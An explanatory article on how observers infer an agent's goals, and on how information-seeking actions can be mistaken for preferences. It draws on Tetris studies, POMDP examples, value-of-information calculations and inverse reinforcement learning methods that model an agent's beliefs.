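# Exploration and information-seeking as a source of error when inferring an agent's goals

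## What is an information-seeking action, and how can it be mistaken for a preference?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program, and the observer is whoever infers its goal. People infer goals constantly and mostly well. For example, someone running towards a bus stop probably wants to catch the bus. Economists do something similar when they infer preferences from purchases, and computer scientists write programs that infer goals automatically.

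Observers usually infer an agent's goals by assuming that it goes where it wants to be and picks what it likes. This assumption fails for an information-seeking action, which the agent takes to find something out. A hiker who climbs a ridge to see where she might camp has no particular wish to be on the ridge, but an observer who watches only the climb could conclude that she likes ridges. Statisticians call this problem a confound, meaning that a second cause produces the same behaviour as the cause under study. Here the observer suspects a liking for ridges, but the hiker climbs because she does not yet know where the good ground is.

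### Rewards and beliefs

Formal work represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what suits the agent better. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that look for a reward function under which observed behaviour would make sense. Usually more than one reward function fits. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that two different reward functions can recommend exactly the same behaviour, in which case no amount of observing that behaviour will distinguish them.

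Any method that infers an agent's preferences from its behavior needs an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the common assumption is that the agent does what is best by its own preferences, with some random noise. In its simplest form, this assumption leaves out what the agent knows. An agent can choose sensibly given its information and still look irrational to an observer who knows more.

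Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot that has a map of an office building but unreliable motors and sensors. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. An agent's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of an agent that acts over time without seeing the full state of the world.

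Their smallest example is a row of four squares with the goal in the third. The other three squares look alike, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. The robot starts with no idea which of the three it is in. If it moves east and does not reach the goal, it should assign a probability of 45% to the second square, 45% to the fourth and 10% to the first. If it moves east again and still does not reach the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to about 74%. Suppose the robot was in the fourth square all along. An observer who can see the whole row has watched it push twice against the end wall with the goal right behind it, and might infer that it prefers to be near walls. But the robot did not know where it was, and the two pushes gave it good reason to turn round.

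An observer can often explain the same behaviour by assuming a different goal or a different belief. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements in a simple grid. A few actions often fit more than one set of preferences, and people who judged the actions also gave a range of explanations. An observer who sees a dog near unattended food can be fairly sure that it wants the food. By contrast, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with AI systems the goals and the beliefs are frequently both in doubt, so the observer has little to go on besides actions.

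### Extra moves in Tetris

The best-known study of actions that look pointless until one considers what the agent learns from them is *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994), which used the video game Tetris. In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player rotates them and shifts them sideways to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio chose the game because time is so short that a player should waste nothing, and because each move takes a piece either nearer to its final position or farther from it.

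An action is pragmatic when its main function is to bring the agent physically closer to its goal. An epistemic action is a physical action that the agent takes to reveal information or make something easier to work out. It may reduce how much the agent has to remember, how many mental steps it needs or how likely it is to make a mistake. For example, a person might scout unfamiliar ground before choosing a campsite, or leave a key in a shoe as a reminder.

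A piece with four orientations arrives in a random one, is about equally likely to end in any of them, and can be turned in only one direction. If players decided where to put such a piece before moving it, they would need 1.5 turns on average. They made more than that, and some turns came within a tenth of a second of the piece's appearance, before it was fully in view.

Kirsh and Maglio thought that acting on an early guess and then correcting it was a poor explanation for skilled players' extra turns. An extra turn takes one to three more key presses to correct, averaging about a quarter of a second each, so practised players should have learned to wait.

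Players' early turns gave more direct evidence that they were seeking information. At the top of the screen only part of a new piece shows, and turning it exposes the rest 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting would. Players turned a half-hidden piece more often when neither its visible part nor its column identified it. When the column alone was enough to identify it, they turned it no more often than a piece that was obvious from the start. None of the players interviewed had noticed that pieces start in different columns, so players were responding to a difference they could not report.

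The other habit was running the piece to the nearest wall and back before dropping it, apparently to count out the column. Players did this in about 1% of drops. It moves the piece away from where the player wants it, which rules out a pragmatic purpose almost by definition. Players also did it more often before long drops, when columns are hardest to judge by eye. Experts dropped a piece from about 16 squares up on average, and from about 20 when they had made this check.

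Extra turns may also replace thinking. A player can turn a piece on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, whereas Kirsh and Maglio estimated from a pilot test with three players that turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200. They concluded that the moves look wasteful only if one assumes that the sole point of acting is to change the world. Moving a piece to the wall and back leaves the board unchanged but makes the player surer of the column. They compared this with a shopper who keeps visiting stores before buying a camera as long as the expected saving from one more store exceeds the cost of the trip. Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it decides than by deciding at once.

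In *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, Maglio, Wenger and Copeland (2003) measured whether an extra turn of a piece helps more than it hinders. Fifteen students judged whether a piece would fit a given gap. They took 528 milliseconds on average with a preview and 673 without one, and by the researchers' measure of mental capacity, this benefit outweighed the added demand of two key presses. But the computer supplied the previews and the students never chose to turn a piece, so the experiment doesn't show why real players do.

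### Do experts make more of these moves, or fewer?

In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* (1996), Maglio and Kirsh reported that the extra turns become more common with practice. They followed two newcomers for about 20 hours each and presented the results for one. He made extra turns with 4% of pieces as a beginner, 5% as an intermediate player and 7% as what they called an expert. Slips of the finger should have affected every shape equally, but the extra turns were more common with some shapes than others. Mixing up a piece with its mirror image did not explain the turns either. Still, these results come from one person, and the rise was three percentage points.

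Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, found the opposite in a much wider sample of 173 games by 59 players, whose best qualifying scores ranged from 867 to 236,305 points. ("Complementary" is a later name for epistemic.) They searched the game logs for such moves using five criteria. The most lenient required only that the piece went both left and right, while the strictest required that it went all the way to a wall and then no more than three squares back. The strongest players made very few such moves by every criterion. One man scored over a million points in a game of 1,281 pieces and turned a piece too far only once.

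The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. Destefano and colleagues estimated that 20 hours of practice would bring a player to no more than about 10,000 points on their scale, and by their looser criteria, the moves become more common with skill among weak players before declining. That pattern would be consistent with both findings. The strict criterion provides weaker evidence than it seems to, because no player above 100,000 points met it with more than 2% of pieces, and Kirsh and Maglio had themselves reported the wall check in about 1% of drops. The later version of the game also showed each piece whole from the start, so players had no reason to turn one early to identify it.

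A bigger problem for an observer is that extra moves have causes besides information-seeking. Destefano and colleagues describe a player who shifts a piece three squares right and then takes it all the way left. The first three moves don't help with the rest, so the player most likely saw a better spot and changed plan. In another of their examples, the player moves the piece to the right wall and then back three squares, and the researchers could not tell whether he was counting columns or had changed his mind.

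Lindstedt and Gray (2020), in *The “cognitive speed-bump”*, describe a cause of extra turns unrelated to seeking information or second thoughts. Their game had a button for each direction of rotation, but weaker players relied almost entirely on one, pressing it three times when a single press of the other would have done. For pieces with four orientations, novices made about 1.13 extra turns per piece, regional champions 0.76, and players at the world championship 0.02. Psychologists who use the game as a test may interpret extra turns differently. *Sociodemographic correlates of cognitive performance in healthy children and adolescents* treats unnecessary turns and movements as faults, and fewer of them as a sign of less impulsivity.

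An expert who makes no extra moves may still be looking for information. Classic Tetris displays the next piece in a box beside the board. Berry (2023), in *No Next Box, No Experts*, compared how 11 championship players did in their normal tournament and in a side event with the box switched off. Without the box, their average fell from 146 cleared rows to 8, and none of them cleared four rows at once, which experts normally do 30 or more times in a game. This was a single event without controls, and other players have done far better without the box by starting at slower speeds. Still, the results suggest that the experts had been gathering information by glancing at the box, which a log of key presses doesn't record.

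### Where the two kinds of action overlap

Kirsh and Maglio conceded that one action can both provide information and advance a goal. Turning a piece in the direction it needs to go anyway may also help the player recognise it. Destefano and colleagues called the early turn "primarily pragmatic". They argued that no amount of thinking could replace it and that any good plan for placing a piece includes identifying it. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, argues that the overlap is large enough to make the distinction suspect, and doubts that pragmatic actions form a type of action in any strong sense.

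The mathematics of POMDPs supports Loader's view. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way also loses time, and one that drives on and crashes also learns that the corridor is a dead end. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, likewise treat the two as intertwined whenever an agent makes a series of decisions under uncertainty.

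The objection is only a limited problem for goal inference, because an observer doesn't need to sort movements into two categories. The observer needs to judge how much an action depended on the agent not knowing something, which means asking whether the agent would still have done it if it had known the answer beforehand. The hiker would have stayed off the ridge. The Tetris player who recognises a piece while turning it the right way would have turned it anyway.

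### Four explanations of one visit

Suppose an observer sees a woman leave her usual route, enter a small shop in a side street and come out five minutes later. She may want something in the shop. She may want information that will improve a later choice (instrumental information-seeking). She may be curious, in the narrow sense of wanting to know something for its own sake even though no later choice depends on it. Or the visit may be random variation in her behavior, with no reason that concerns the shop.

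| Explanation | Everyday example | Once she knows what is there |
|---|---|---|
| She wants what is there | She buys her bread in the shop | She keeps coming while the bread is good |
| She wants information for a later choice | She asks the price of a camera before deciding where to buy one | She returns only if this shop had the best offer |
| She is curious | She looks in to see what a new shop sells, with no thought of buying | She has little reason to return, and may look into the next unfamiliar shop |
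| She acted at random | She drifts into a side street while out for a stroll | She is as likely to turn in there as before |

The four can mix, and it is seldom possible to tell them apart from a single visit. Experiments can separate them better by controlling what the agent knows. Repeated visits don't settle the question either, because some facts need checking more than once. Berry gives the example of a cook who tastes a dish to judge whether it needs salt. The cook may taste it five times in half an hour, since the dish changes as it simmers. Someone counting spoonfuls would think the cook was hungry and would expect the tasting to continue after the seasoning was right.

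Mistaking a search for information for a preference leads to wrong predictions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, point out that people attribute goals and beliefs to AI systems in order to predict what they will do in untested situations. A correctly inferred preference carries over to those situations, but an agent stops searching for information once it has its answer, and starts again elsewhere when it meets a new unknown. Some AI agents are now designed to search. InfoSeeker, a language-model agent introduced in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025), looks through its past actions for signs of uncertainty, tries things out to test its assumptions, and only then refines its plan for the task. An observer who mistook those trial actions for the agent's aims would expect them to continue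 after the agent had learned enough to stop.

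## What does an observer conclude if the value of information is left out?

When an observer mistakes an agent's information-seeking for a goal, the size of the error depends on how much the information was worth to the agent. Decision theorists have a way to calculate that value, which can also be used to work out how quickly the observer becomes sure of something false.

### The value of looking first

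As a formula, the value of information is:

```
value of information = Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[reward | a, o]  −  maxₐ E[reward | a]
```

Here o is something the agent might observe, P(o) is its probability, a is an available choice, and E is the reward the agent can expect on average. The formula takes the reward the agent can expect if it sees o before choosing and subtracts the reward it can expect if it must choose without seeing o. The result is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. It is zero when nothing the agent might see would change its choice.

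Suppose an agent plays many rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always holds 6 points. Box B holds either 10 or 0 with equal chance, redrawn at the start of each round. The agent can walk to a window to see what B holds, but it loses 1 point by doing so. If it doesn't look, it should take A and get 6, since B averages only 5. If it looks first, it should take B when B holds 10 and A when B holds 0, which averages 8. The information is therefore worth 2 points, and the agent averages 7 after losing 1 for the walk. It should look in every round, because what B held last round doesn't predict what it holds now.

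Looking through the window is worth less when the choice is easier. If A gave 9 points, looking first would raise the average from 9 to 9.5, but the walk would take away a whole point. Looking is worth the most, 2.5 points, when A gives 5 and the agent has no reason to favour either box.

According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, analysts typically measure the value of information by the expected gain in money when the decision maker is indifferent to risk. When risk matters, they use either the expected gain in utility or the highest price the decision maker should pay for the information. In the box game, the payoffs are already in units of the agent's own reward, so every method gives 2.

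### How information enters the value of an action

Few searches consist of one look followed by one choice. In a POMDP, everything the agent does later can depend on what it observes now. Kaelbling and colleagues write the value of taking action a in belief state b as follows:

```
Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)  +  γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′)
V(b)    = maxₐ Q(b, a)
```

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of acting now partly through the value of the agent's next position. The first sum is the immediate reward, averaged over the states s that the agent thinks possible. In the second sum, b′ is the agent's belief state after it takes action a and observes o, and V(b′) is what it can expect if it acts as well as possible from then on. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

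Information enters the equation through V(b′), not as a separate term. An agent that is nearly certain of the state can choose an action to suit it, while an unsure agent has to compromise. Kaelbling and colleagues show that V is convex, so the average value of the beliefs an agent might hold after looking is never below the value of its belief before looking. In the box game, even odds on B are worth 6 to an agent about to choose a box. Certainty that B is full is worth 10, and certainty that it is empty is worth 6. These two values average 8, so the value of information is again 2.

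If an observer assumes that the agent already knows the state, then in the observer's model nothing the agent sees can change its belief or raise the expected value of its later choices. A trip to the window would only take time and effort.

Kaelbling and colleagues also give an example in which a single look is not enough. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door to the reward scores +10, and opening the door to the tiger scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1 and places the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door at random scores −45 on average. After listening once, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, but opening a door would still score −6.5 on average, so it should not open one yet. Because listening once doesn't change the decision, the formula for a single look gives it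 a value of zero. If the agent listens twice and the results agree, it is 97% sure, and opening a door scores about +6.7 on average. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

If the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, the required lead rises from two to five. An observer who assumed that the agent knew where the tiger was would see it repeatedly accept a penalty to listen, and do so more often the worse its hearing was. This behavior would be quite consistent with an agent that likes the sound of tigers.

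### What five visits to the window prove

In the box example, suppose the observer considers two possible goals. Either the agent cares only about the boxes and the window is worth nothing to it in itself, or the agent enjoys being at the window and gets 2 points of reward from each visit. The agent actually cares only about the boxes.

The observer allows for random noise in the agent's choices by using a common rule called softmax choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of α times its expected utility, as in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. When α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it picks the best option more reliably. At α = 1, called unit temperature, the probability of a visit is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is how much better it is for the agent to visit the window than to go straight to the boxes. To keep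 the arithmetic short, we assume that once the agent reaches the boxes, it always takes the one it thinks is better.

An observer who assumes the agent is fully informed thinks it has nothing to learn at the window. If the window is worthless to the agent, d is −1 and the probability of a visit is 0.27. If the window is worth 2, d is +1 and the probability is 0.73. Each visit therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the false goal by 2.7.

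An observer who models the agent's uncertainty adds the information's value, 2 points, to d under each hypothesis. This raises d to +1 and +3, and the probabilities of a visit to 0.73 and 0.95. Because a visit is now likely under either hypothesis, it is only weak evidence about which is true.

| What the observer assumes | Chance of a visit if the window is worthless | Chance of a visit if it is worth 2 | Effect of one visit on the odds for the false goal | Effect of five visits |
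|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows what B holds | 0.27 | 0.73 | × 2.7 | × 148 |
| The agent does not know | 0.73 | 0.95 | × 1.3 | × 3.8 |

The observer who leaves out the value of information starts from even odds and, after five visits, is more than 99% sure that the agent likes the window.

Longer observation makes this worse. The agent visits in about 15 rounds out of 20. For the observer who assumes full knowledge, the five skipped visits cancel out five of the actual visits, and the remaining ten raise the odds for the false goal to about 22,000 to one. The observer who models uncertainty reaches odds of about 110 to one for the true goal. Most of that evidence comes from the skipped visits, since an agent that needed the information and also liked the window would rarely skip one.

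Large data sets therefore do not prevent this error. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL and its counterpart in economics. The largest published application they know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. That much data reduces the effect of chance, but if an observer were wrong about what the travellers knew, more trips would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

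Checking predictions doesn't expose the mistake either, as long as the game stays the same. The observer who believes the agent is well informed and loves the window expects visits in 73% of rounds, which is exactly how often they happen. Telling the agent what B holds before each round exposes the mistake. The observer still expects visits 73% of the time, but the agent now has nothing to find out and visits only 27% of the time. Because the assumption of full knowledge is now true, the two hypotheses predict different behavior again, and each skipped visit multiplies the odds for the right goal by 2.7. Methods of goal inference face a similar problem in the light-dark task, where an agent detours to a lit area to learn where it is.

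### Steinhardt and Evans on wrong models of the agent

The observer in the box game has a misspecified model, meaning that the true explanation is not among those it considers. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe how misspecified models cause errors in IRL. An observer may be mistaken about the agent's available actions, its information, or its long-term plans. For example, an observer who wrongly believes that an agent could have done something may conclude that the agent strongly preferred not to.

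If an agent knows more than the observer thinks, a good plan can look irrational. If it knows less, the observer may conclude that it doesn't want something it merely failed to find. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. An IRL program that assumed the person knew this would infer some other preference, such as a wish to go for a walk. They also mention a person who takes a drug widely known not to work. This person may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

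*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* contains a worked version of the closed cafe example. An agent takes a roundabout route on a map that includes a Noodle Shop, which is closed. If the agent was confident that the shop was open, the best explanation of the route is that it badly wanted noodles. If it did not believe the shop was open, the route is no evidence of how much it likes noodles. The observer cannot see what the agent believed, and so cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

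Adding a belief state does not prevent every error of this kind. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who keeps forgetting passwords and having to reset them. A program reading the key presses might infer that resetting passwords is the person's goal. POMDP-style models handle this badly because people forget some strings of characters and not others. Similarly, an observer who models uncertainty but assumes the agent has a perfect memory would misinterpret someone who goes back to the window because they have forgotten what they saw.

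Their discussion of long-term plans applies to information-seeking too, since looking something up takes effort now and helps later. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program with the correct explanation could be right every time, but small errors in its account of the plan could bring it below 99%. Anyone who chose the more accurate program might then keep the wrong one, which would go on predicting boring tasks even after a shortcut to the goal opened up.

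Steinhardt and Evans call it reasonable to object that real behaviour is richer than this, and that the details of how someone studies, for example, would show that they are studying for an exam and not for fun. But they point to the history of language modelling. Linguists had good grounds for thinking that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that ignored this structure and predicted each word from the ones before it scored better. This example shows that a better explanation can make less accurate predictions, but not how often this happens in goal inference.

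They also ran a small simulation in which the observer's model left out procrastination rather than ignorance. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a standard model, in which she chooses optimally apart from softmax noise, assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it after all, the model's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because only a great deal of noise could explain the whole sequence. A model that allowed for people giving too much weight to the present never assigned a high probability to her not caring. The agent in the box game never does anything that would contradict its observer in this way, so the false conclusion can last the whole game.

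### Excusing a real preference as mere checking

Modelling uncertainty doesn't help when the agent isn't uncertain. Suppose the agent knows what B holds in every round and goes to the window because it enjoys the view, which is worth 2 points to it. It visits 73% of the time. An observer who thinks the agent needs to check what B holds would expect the same rate from an agent with no interest in the view. After 15 visits in 20 rounds, this observer puts the odds at about 110 to one that the agent visits only for information, and so misses its real preference for the view.

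An observer can tell the two cases apart by which box the agent takes, but not by counting more visits to the window, because the visit rates are identical. An agent that doesn't know what B holds takes A when it skips the window. An agent that does know takes B whenever B holds 10, so it goes straight to B on about half of the rounds when it skips the window.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) argues that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to find the right one when several fit the same behaviour. An observer who can assume any beliefs for the agent can explain away much of its behaviour as information-seeking. The paper proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and using it to learn how behaviour relates to reward.

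An observer can also test whether the agent went to the window for information by asking what that information should have been worth. If A paid 10, nothing seen through the window could improve the choice of box, so an agent that went there only to check would have no reason to go. Such an agent should also visit less often when the walk takes more effort, but so would an agent that likes the view. Seeing whether visits change with the value of the information is therefore the better test.

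*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats the cost of information as something to estimate along with the goal. Its agent is rationally inattentive, meaning it decides how closely to look by weighing what it would learn against that cost. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the agent's actions to be rational under some utility function and some cost of information. If the actions fail those conditions, costly information cannot explain them as rational, at least for an agent of this type. Actions that meet the conditions may still fit several combinations of utility function and information cost, especially when the observer does not know the agent's initial beliefs.

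### When the records leave out what the agent saw

The observers so far have seen everything the agent did but misjudged what it knew. An observer's records may also lack something the agent saw, as the Tetris key-press logs lacked the experts' glances at the next piece. Suppose a camera covers the boxes but not the window, and the agent looks through the window in every round. The recording shows it taking A half the time and B half the time, for no visible reason. Under softmax choice, equal frequencies mean equal values, so the observer would conclude that the agent is indifferent between the boxes, even though it picked the better box every time.

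Economists have faced this problem for decades in models of dynamic discrete choice, their counterpart to IRL. Rawat and Rust explain that an optimal agent in a fully described situation should generally do the same thing every time, yet people's recorded choices vary. Economists explain the variation by assuming that the analyst sees only part of what the agent sees, which makes a fixed rule look random. They treat the unseen part as random shocks to preference and, with a suitable assumption about those shocks, derive the same softmax formula. This treatment fits passing whims better than facts the agent deliberately looked up.

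*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the data set leaves out blood pressure. Ordinary IRL might conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose the wrong treatment 25% of the time. It is just as plausible that they chose correctly every time, for a reason missing from the records. Benac and colleagues distinguish this case from partial observation, where part of the world is hidden from both the agent and the researcher.

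Missing data is easier to deal with when the gaps are visible. An earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019), covers recordings with gaps of this kind, such as the tracks of vehicles whose GPS signal comes and goes. It gives a practical way to calculate how probable an incomplete track is under a given reward function, and the amount of computation does not grow with the number of gaps. An observer can see where a track is incomplete, but nothing in a data set without a blood pressure column shows that blood pressure is missing.

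Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing for the experts' actions to look optimal, without trying to recover the missing facts. Their method first fits ordinary IRL to the recorded data and holds the resulting reward function constant. It then gives each recorded episode its own adjustments to the reward, penalises large ones, and searches for a small set that explains the actions that function doesn't. The penalty applies once per episode rather than once per decision, since one unrecorded fact can influence many decisions. The total size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing.

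The researchers first tested this on simulated navigation, where they knew what was hidden. In one task, a hidden fact determined whether the agent turned left or right at a certain place. Ordinary IRL matched 68% of the actions there, while the adjusted version matched over 99%. The measured size was 1.2 when one hidden fact governed one turn, 1.1 when one fact governed two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts governed one turn each. In a cancer treatment simulator, the size rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as the researchers withheld more of the patient's condition.

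They then used real records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure. The records contained 14 clinical variables and the time. With all of these, ordinary IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' treatment decisions and the adjusted version matched 89%, with a size of 5.6. With the time alone, the size was 13.7. Adding variables that predict little about treatment left it almost unchanged at 13.6, so the size does not simply reflect the number of variables.

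The gains in accuracy are weaker evidence than they look, because each episode's adjustments are fitted to the same actions they explain. Without a penalty, the adjustments could simply encode those actions. The sizes of the adjustments are more convincing, because in the simulations they tracked the amount of information that the researchers had hidden. In the hospital data, the figure of 5.6 depends on the assumption that the clinicians acted close to optimally for a shared goal. Doctors who made mistakes or weighed risks differently would also produce a positive figure. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between the two explanations depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors.

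An observer can also misread a search for information when its results are missing from the data. If a hospital's records show that a doctor ordered a test but not what it found, the test seems pointless and the treatment that followed seems arbitrary. The observer could then make both mistakes about the same case, inferring that the doctor likes ordering tests and that she has no firm view about treatment.

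## Can a method that models the agent's beliefs recover the right goal?

An observer who ignores what the agent knows can become very sure of a false goal. The natural remedy is to estimate the agent's beliefs together with its goal. Several research groups have built methods that do this, and in simulations the estimates usually come close to the truth. These tests are favourable because the simulated agents mostly reason just as the method assumes. The methods also require the observer to know a good deal about the agent beforehand.

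### How the calculation works

The methods use different mathematics but follow much the same procedure:

1. The observer picks a candidate explanation. It consists of a reward function and a starting belief for the agent, and it may also specify how good the agent's senses are.
2. The observer solves the agent's POMDP for that candidate. The solution is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the agent's best action in every belief state. The policy includes a trip to gather information wherever the trip is worth its cost.
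3. The observer works out what the agent could have seen along the way, and so what it could have believed at each moment.
4. The observer scores the candidate by how probable it makes the actions that the agent actually took.
5. The observer moves on to candidates with better scores, or else compares many candidates and gives each a probability.

As a formula, steps 3 and 4 are:

```
score = Σ  Πₜ P(oₜ | sₜ) · P(aₜ | bₜ)
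```

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, oₜ is what the agent observed, bₜ is its belief state after that observation, and aₜ is its action. The observer has a record of the states and actions but not the observations, so the sum runs over every sequence of observations the agent might have had.

In the tiger problem, suppose the tiger is behind the left door. The observer can see the tiger but cannot hear what the agent hears. The agent listens twice and opens the right door. It might want the reward, or it might want to meet the tiger, in which case the scores for the two doors are swapped. With either goal, the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, so the listening doesn't help the observer tell which goal the agent has.

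An agent that wants the reward opens the right door only if it has heard the tiger on the left twice, a probability of 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. An agent that wants the tiger opens the right door only if it has misheard twice, a probability of 2%. The choice of door therefore favours the reward as the agent's goal by 32 to one. If the agent had listened four times, two sequences of sounds could explain its choice under each goal. The observer would add their probabilities, and the ratio would still be 32 to one.

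The same calculation keeps the observer from reading too much into a mistake. Suppose the agent listens twice and then opens the door to the tiger. An observer who assumes that the agent knew where the tiger was must conclude that it either wanted the tiger or opened the wrong door by accident. An observer who models the agent's unreliable hearing knows that an agent looking for the reward will do this about 2% of the time. If one agent in a thousand wants the tiger, the probability that this one does rises to only 3%.

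### Earlier methods

Step 3 is easy if the observer knows what the agent saw. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, extended IRL to POMDPs under this assumption. They criticized most earlier methods for assuming an omniscient agent. In their version, the observer knows the whole POMDP except the reward function, and has either the agent's complete policy or a record of its actions and observations.

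One of their examples is a telephone system that cannot reliably determine what a caller said. Its designers need a reward function that balances the reward for successful calls against the penalties for failed calls and for asking the caller for more information. In practice, they adjusted these numbers by hand until the system behaved well. If the designers already have a policy they like, IRL can infer a reward function that would produce it.

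The first of two difficulties Choi and Kim faced was that many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. They chose the function under which the agent's policy beats the alternatives by the largest total margin, with a penalty for functions that have many non-zero entries. This is a convention for choosing among explanations and adds no evidence about the agent. Rawat and Rust cite a 2010 criticism that margin methods treat the demonstrated behaviour as a clear winner that must beat every alternative by a fixed amount.

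The second difficulty is the amount of computation. An agent with full information in a finite world has a finite number of policies, but an agent that acts on its beliefs has infinitely many, because beliefs vary continuously. Choi and Kim wrote the agent's policy as a flow chart, in which each box names an action and each arrow leaving it names an observation. They then compared this chart only with slightly altered ones, and only at a sample of beliefs. An optimal policy must pass these comparisons, but a policy that passes them may not be optimal. With two boxes, two actions and two observations, 16 charts differ from the original by at most one step, and a theorem from earlier work on POMDPs reduces these to four.

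Also in 2011, Ramírez and Geffner's *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* set the observer the narrower task of estimating how probable each of several possible goals is after seeing part of the agent's behaviour. It used planning software, which normally works out what an agent should do, to infer what the agent is trying to do. The method assumes that the agent and the observer share the same POMDP, except that only the agent knows the true goal. The agent may therefore be unsure where things are, but it cannot be wrong about how the world works unless the observer is wrong too.

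A real animal may well be wrong about how the world works. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) describe such an animal as rational but not optimal, because it does what is best according to its own flawed model of the world. Their method estimates the reward function and the animal's model together.

Their test was a task called "catching fireflies", which neuroscientists had already used with animals in virtual reality. A target blinks on the ground, and the agent earns a reward if it stops close enough to where the target was. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to judge how far it has travelled by watching the ground's texture flow past. An agent that overestimates its own speed tends to stop short. An observer who assumed that the agent knew its position might conclude that it cared little about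 reaching the target.

Solving a new POMDP for every candidate would be slow, so Kwon and colleagues trained one pair of neural networks on the whole family of candidates, with the candidate's parameters as an input. Their program then draws 50 sequences of observations that the agent might have had, scores the recorded actions against them, adjusts the parameters to improve the score, and repeats. They tested it on a simulated agent from the same family of models that the program searched. Using records of 500 fireflies, each with 5 to 15 time points, they got estimates that closely matched the agent's true parameters. They used a simulated agent because they wanted to test the method on a case with a known answer before turning to animals, whose true parameters nobody knows.

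### The light-dark experiment

Straub and colleagues directly tested whether a method that models the agent's beliefs can distinguish going to a place for information from liking the place itself. They thank an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of their paper for suggesting that the method could not.

Their agent moves across a flat space towards a target but has only noisy measurements of its own position. A light stands at horizontal position 5, and the measurements get worse with distance from it:

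```
y = x + σ · |x₁ − 5| · w
```

Here x is the agent's true position, x₁ is its horizontal coordinate, y is the measurement, and w is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The parameter σ sets how quickly measurements get noisier with distance from the light. If σ is 0.2, a measurement taken 5 units from the light has a standard deviation of 1, and one taken 1 unit away has a standard deviation of 0.2. The target lies away from the light, so it helps the agent to move toward the light first, locate itself, and then head for the target.

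The agent acts to keep the following cost as low as possible:

```
J = (x_T − p)² + Σₜ [ ½ uₜ² + c · (xₜ,₁ − 5)² ]
```

The first term is the squared distance between the agent's final position x_T and the target p. In the sum, uₜ is the effort the agent puts into moving at time t, and c measures how much the agent likes the light for its own sake. If c is 0, the agent cares only about the target and saving effort. If c is 0.1, every time step the agent spends 5 units from the light adds a penalty of 2.5. The parameter c plays the same role as the points for enjoying the window in the box game.

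Straub and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with c = 0 and σ = 0.2. As expected, the agent went to the light and then to the target. They then estimated p, c and σ from these trajectories using their own method, which models the agent's beliefs, and a baseline from maximum causal entropy, a standard family of IRL methods. The baseline treats variation in behaviour as randomness in the agent's choices and has no model of what the agent cannot see.

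Both methods found the target. The method that models beliefs also estimated c and σ close to their true values, so it correctly attributed the detour to the agent's poor sight. The baseline got σ wrong and attributed the detour to a desire to be in the right-hand part of the room.

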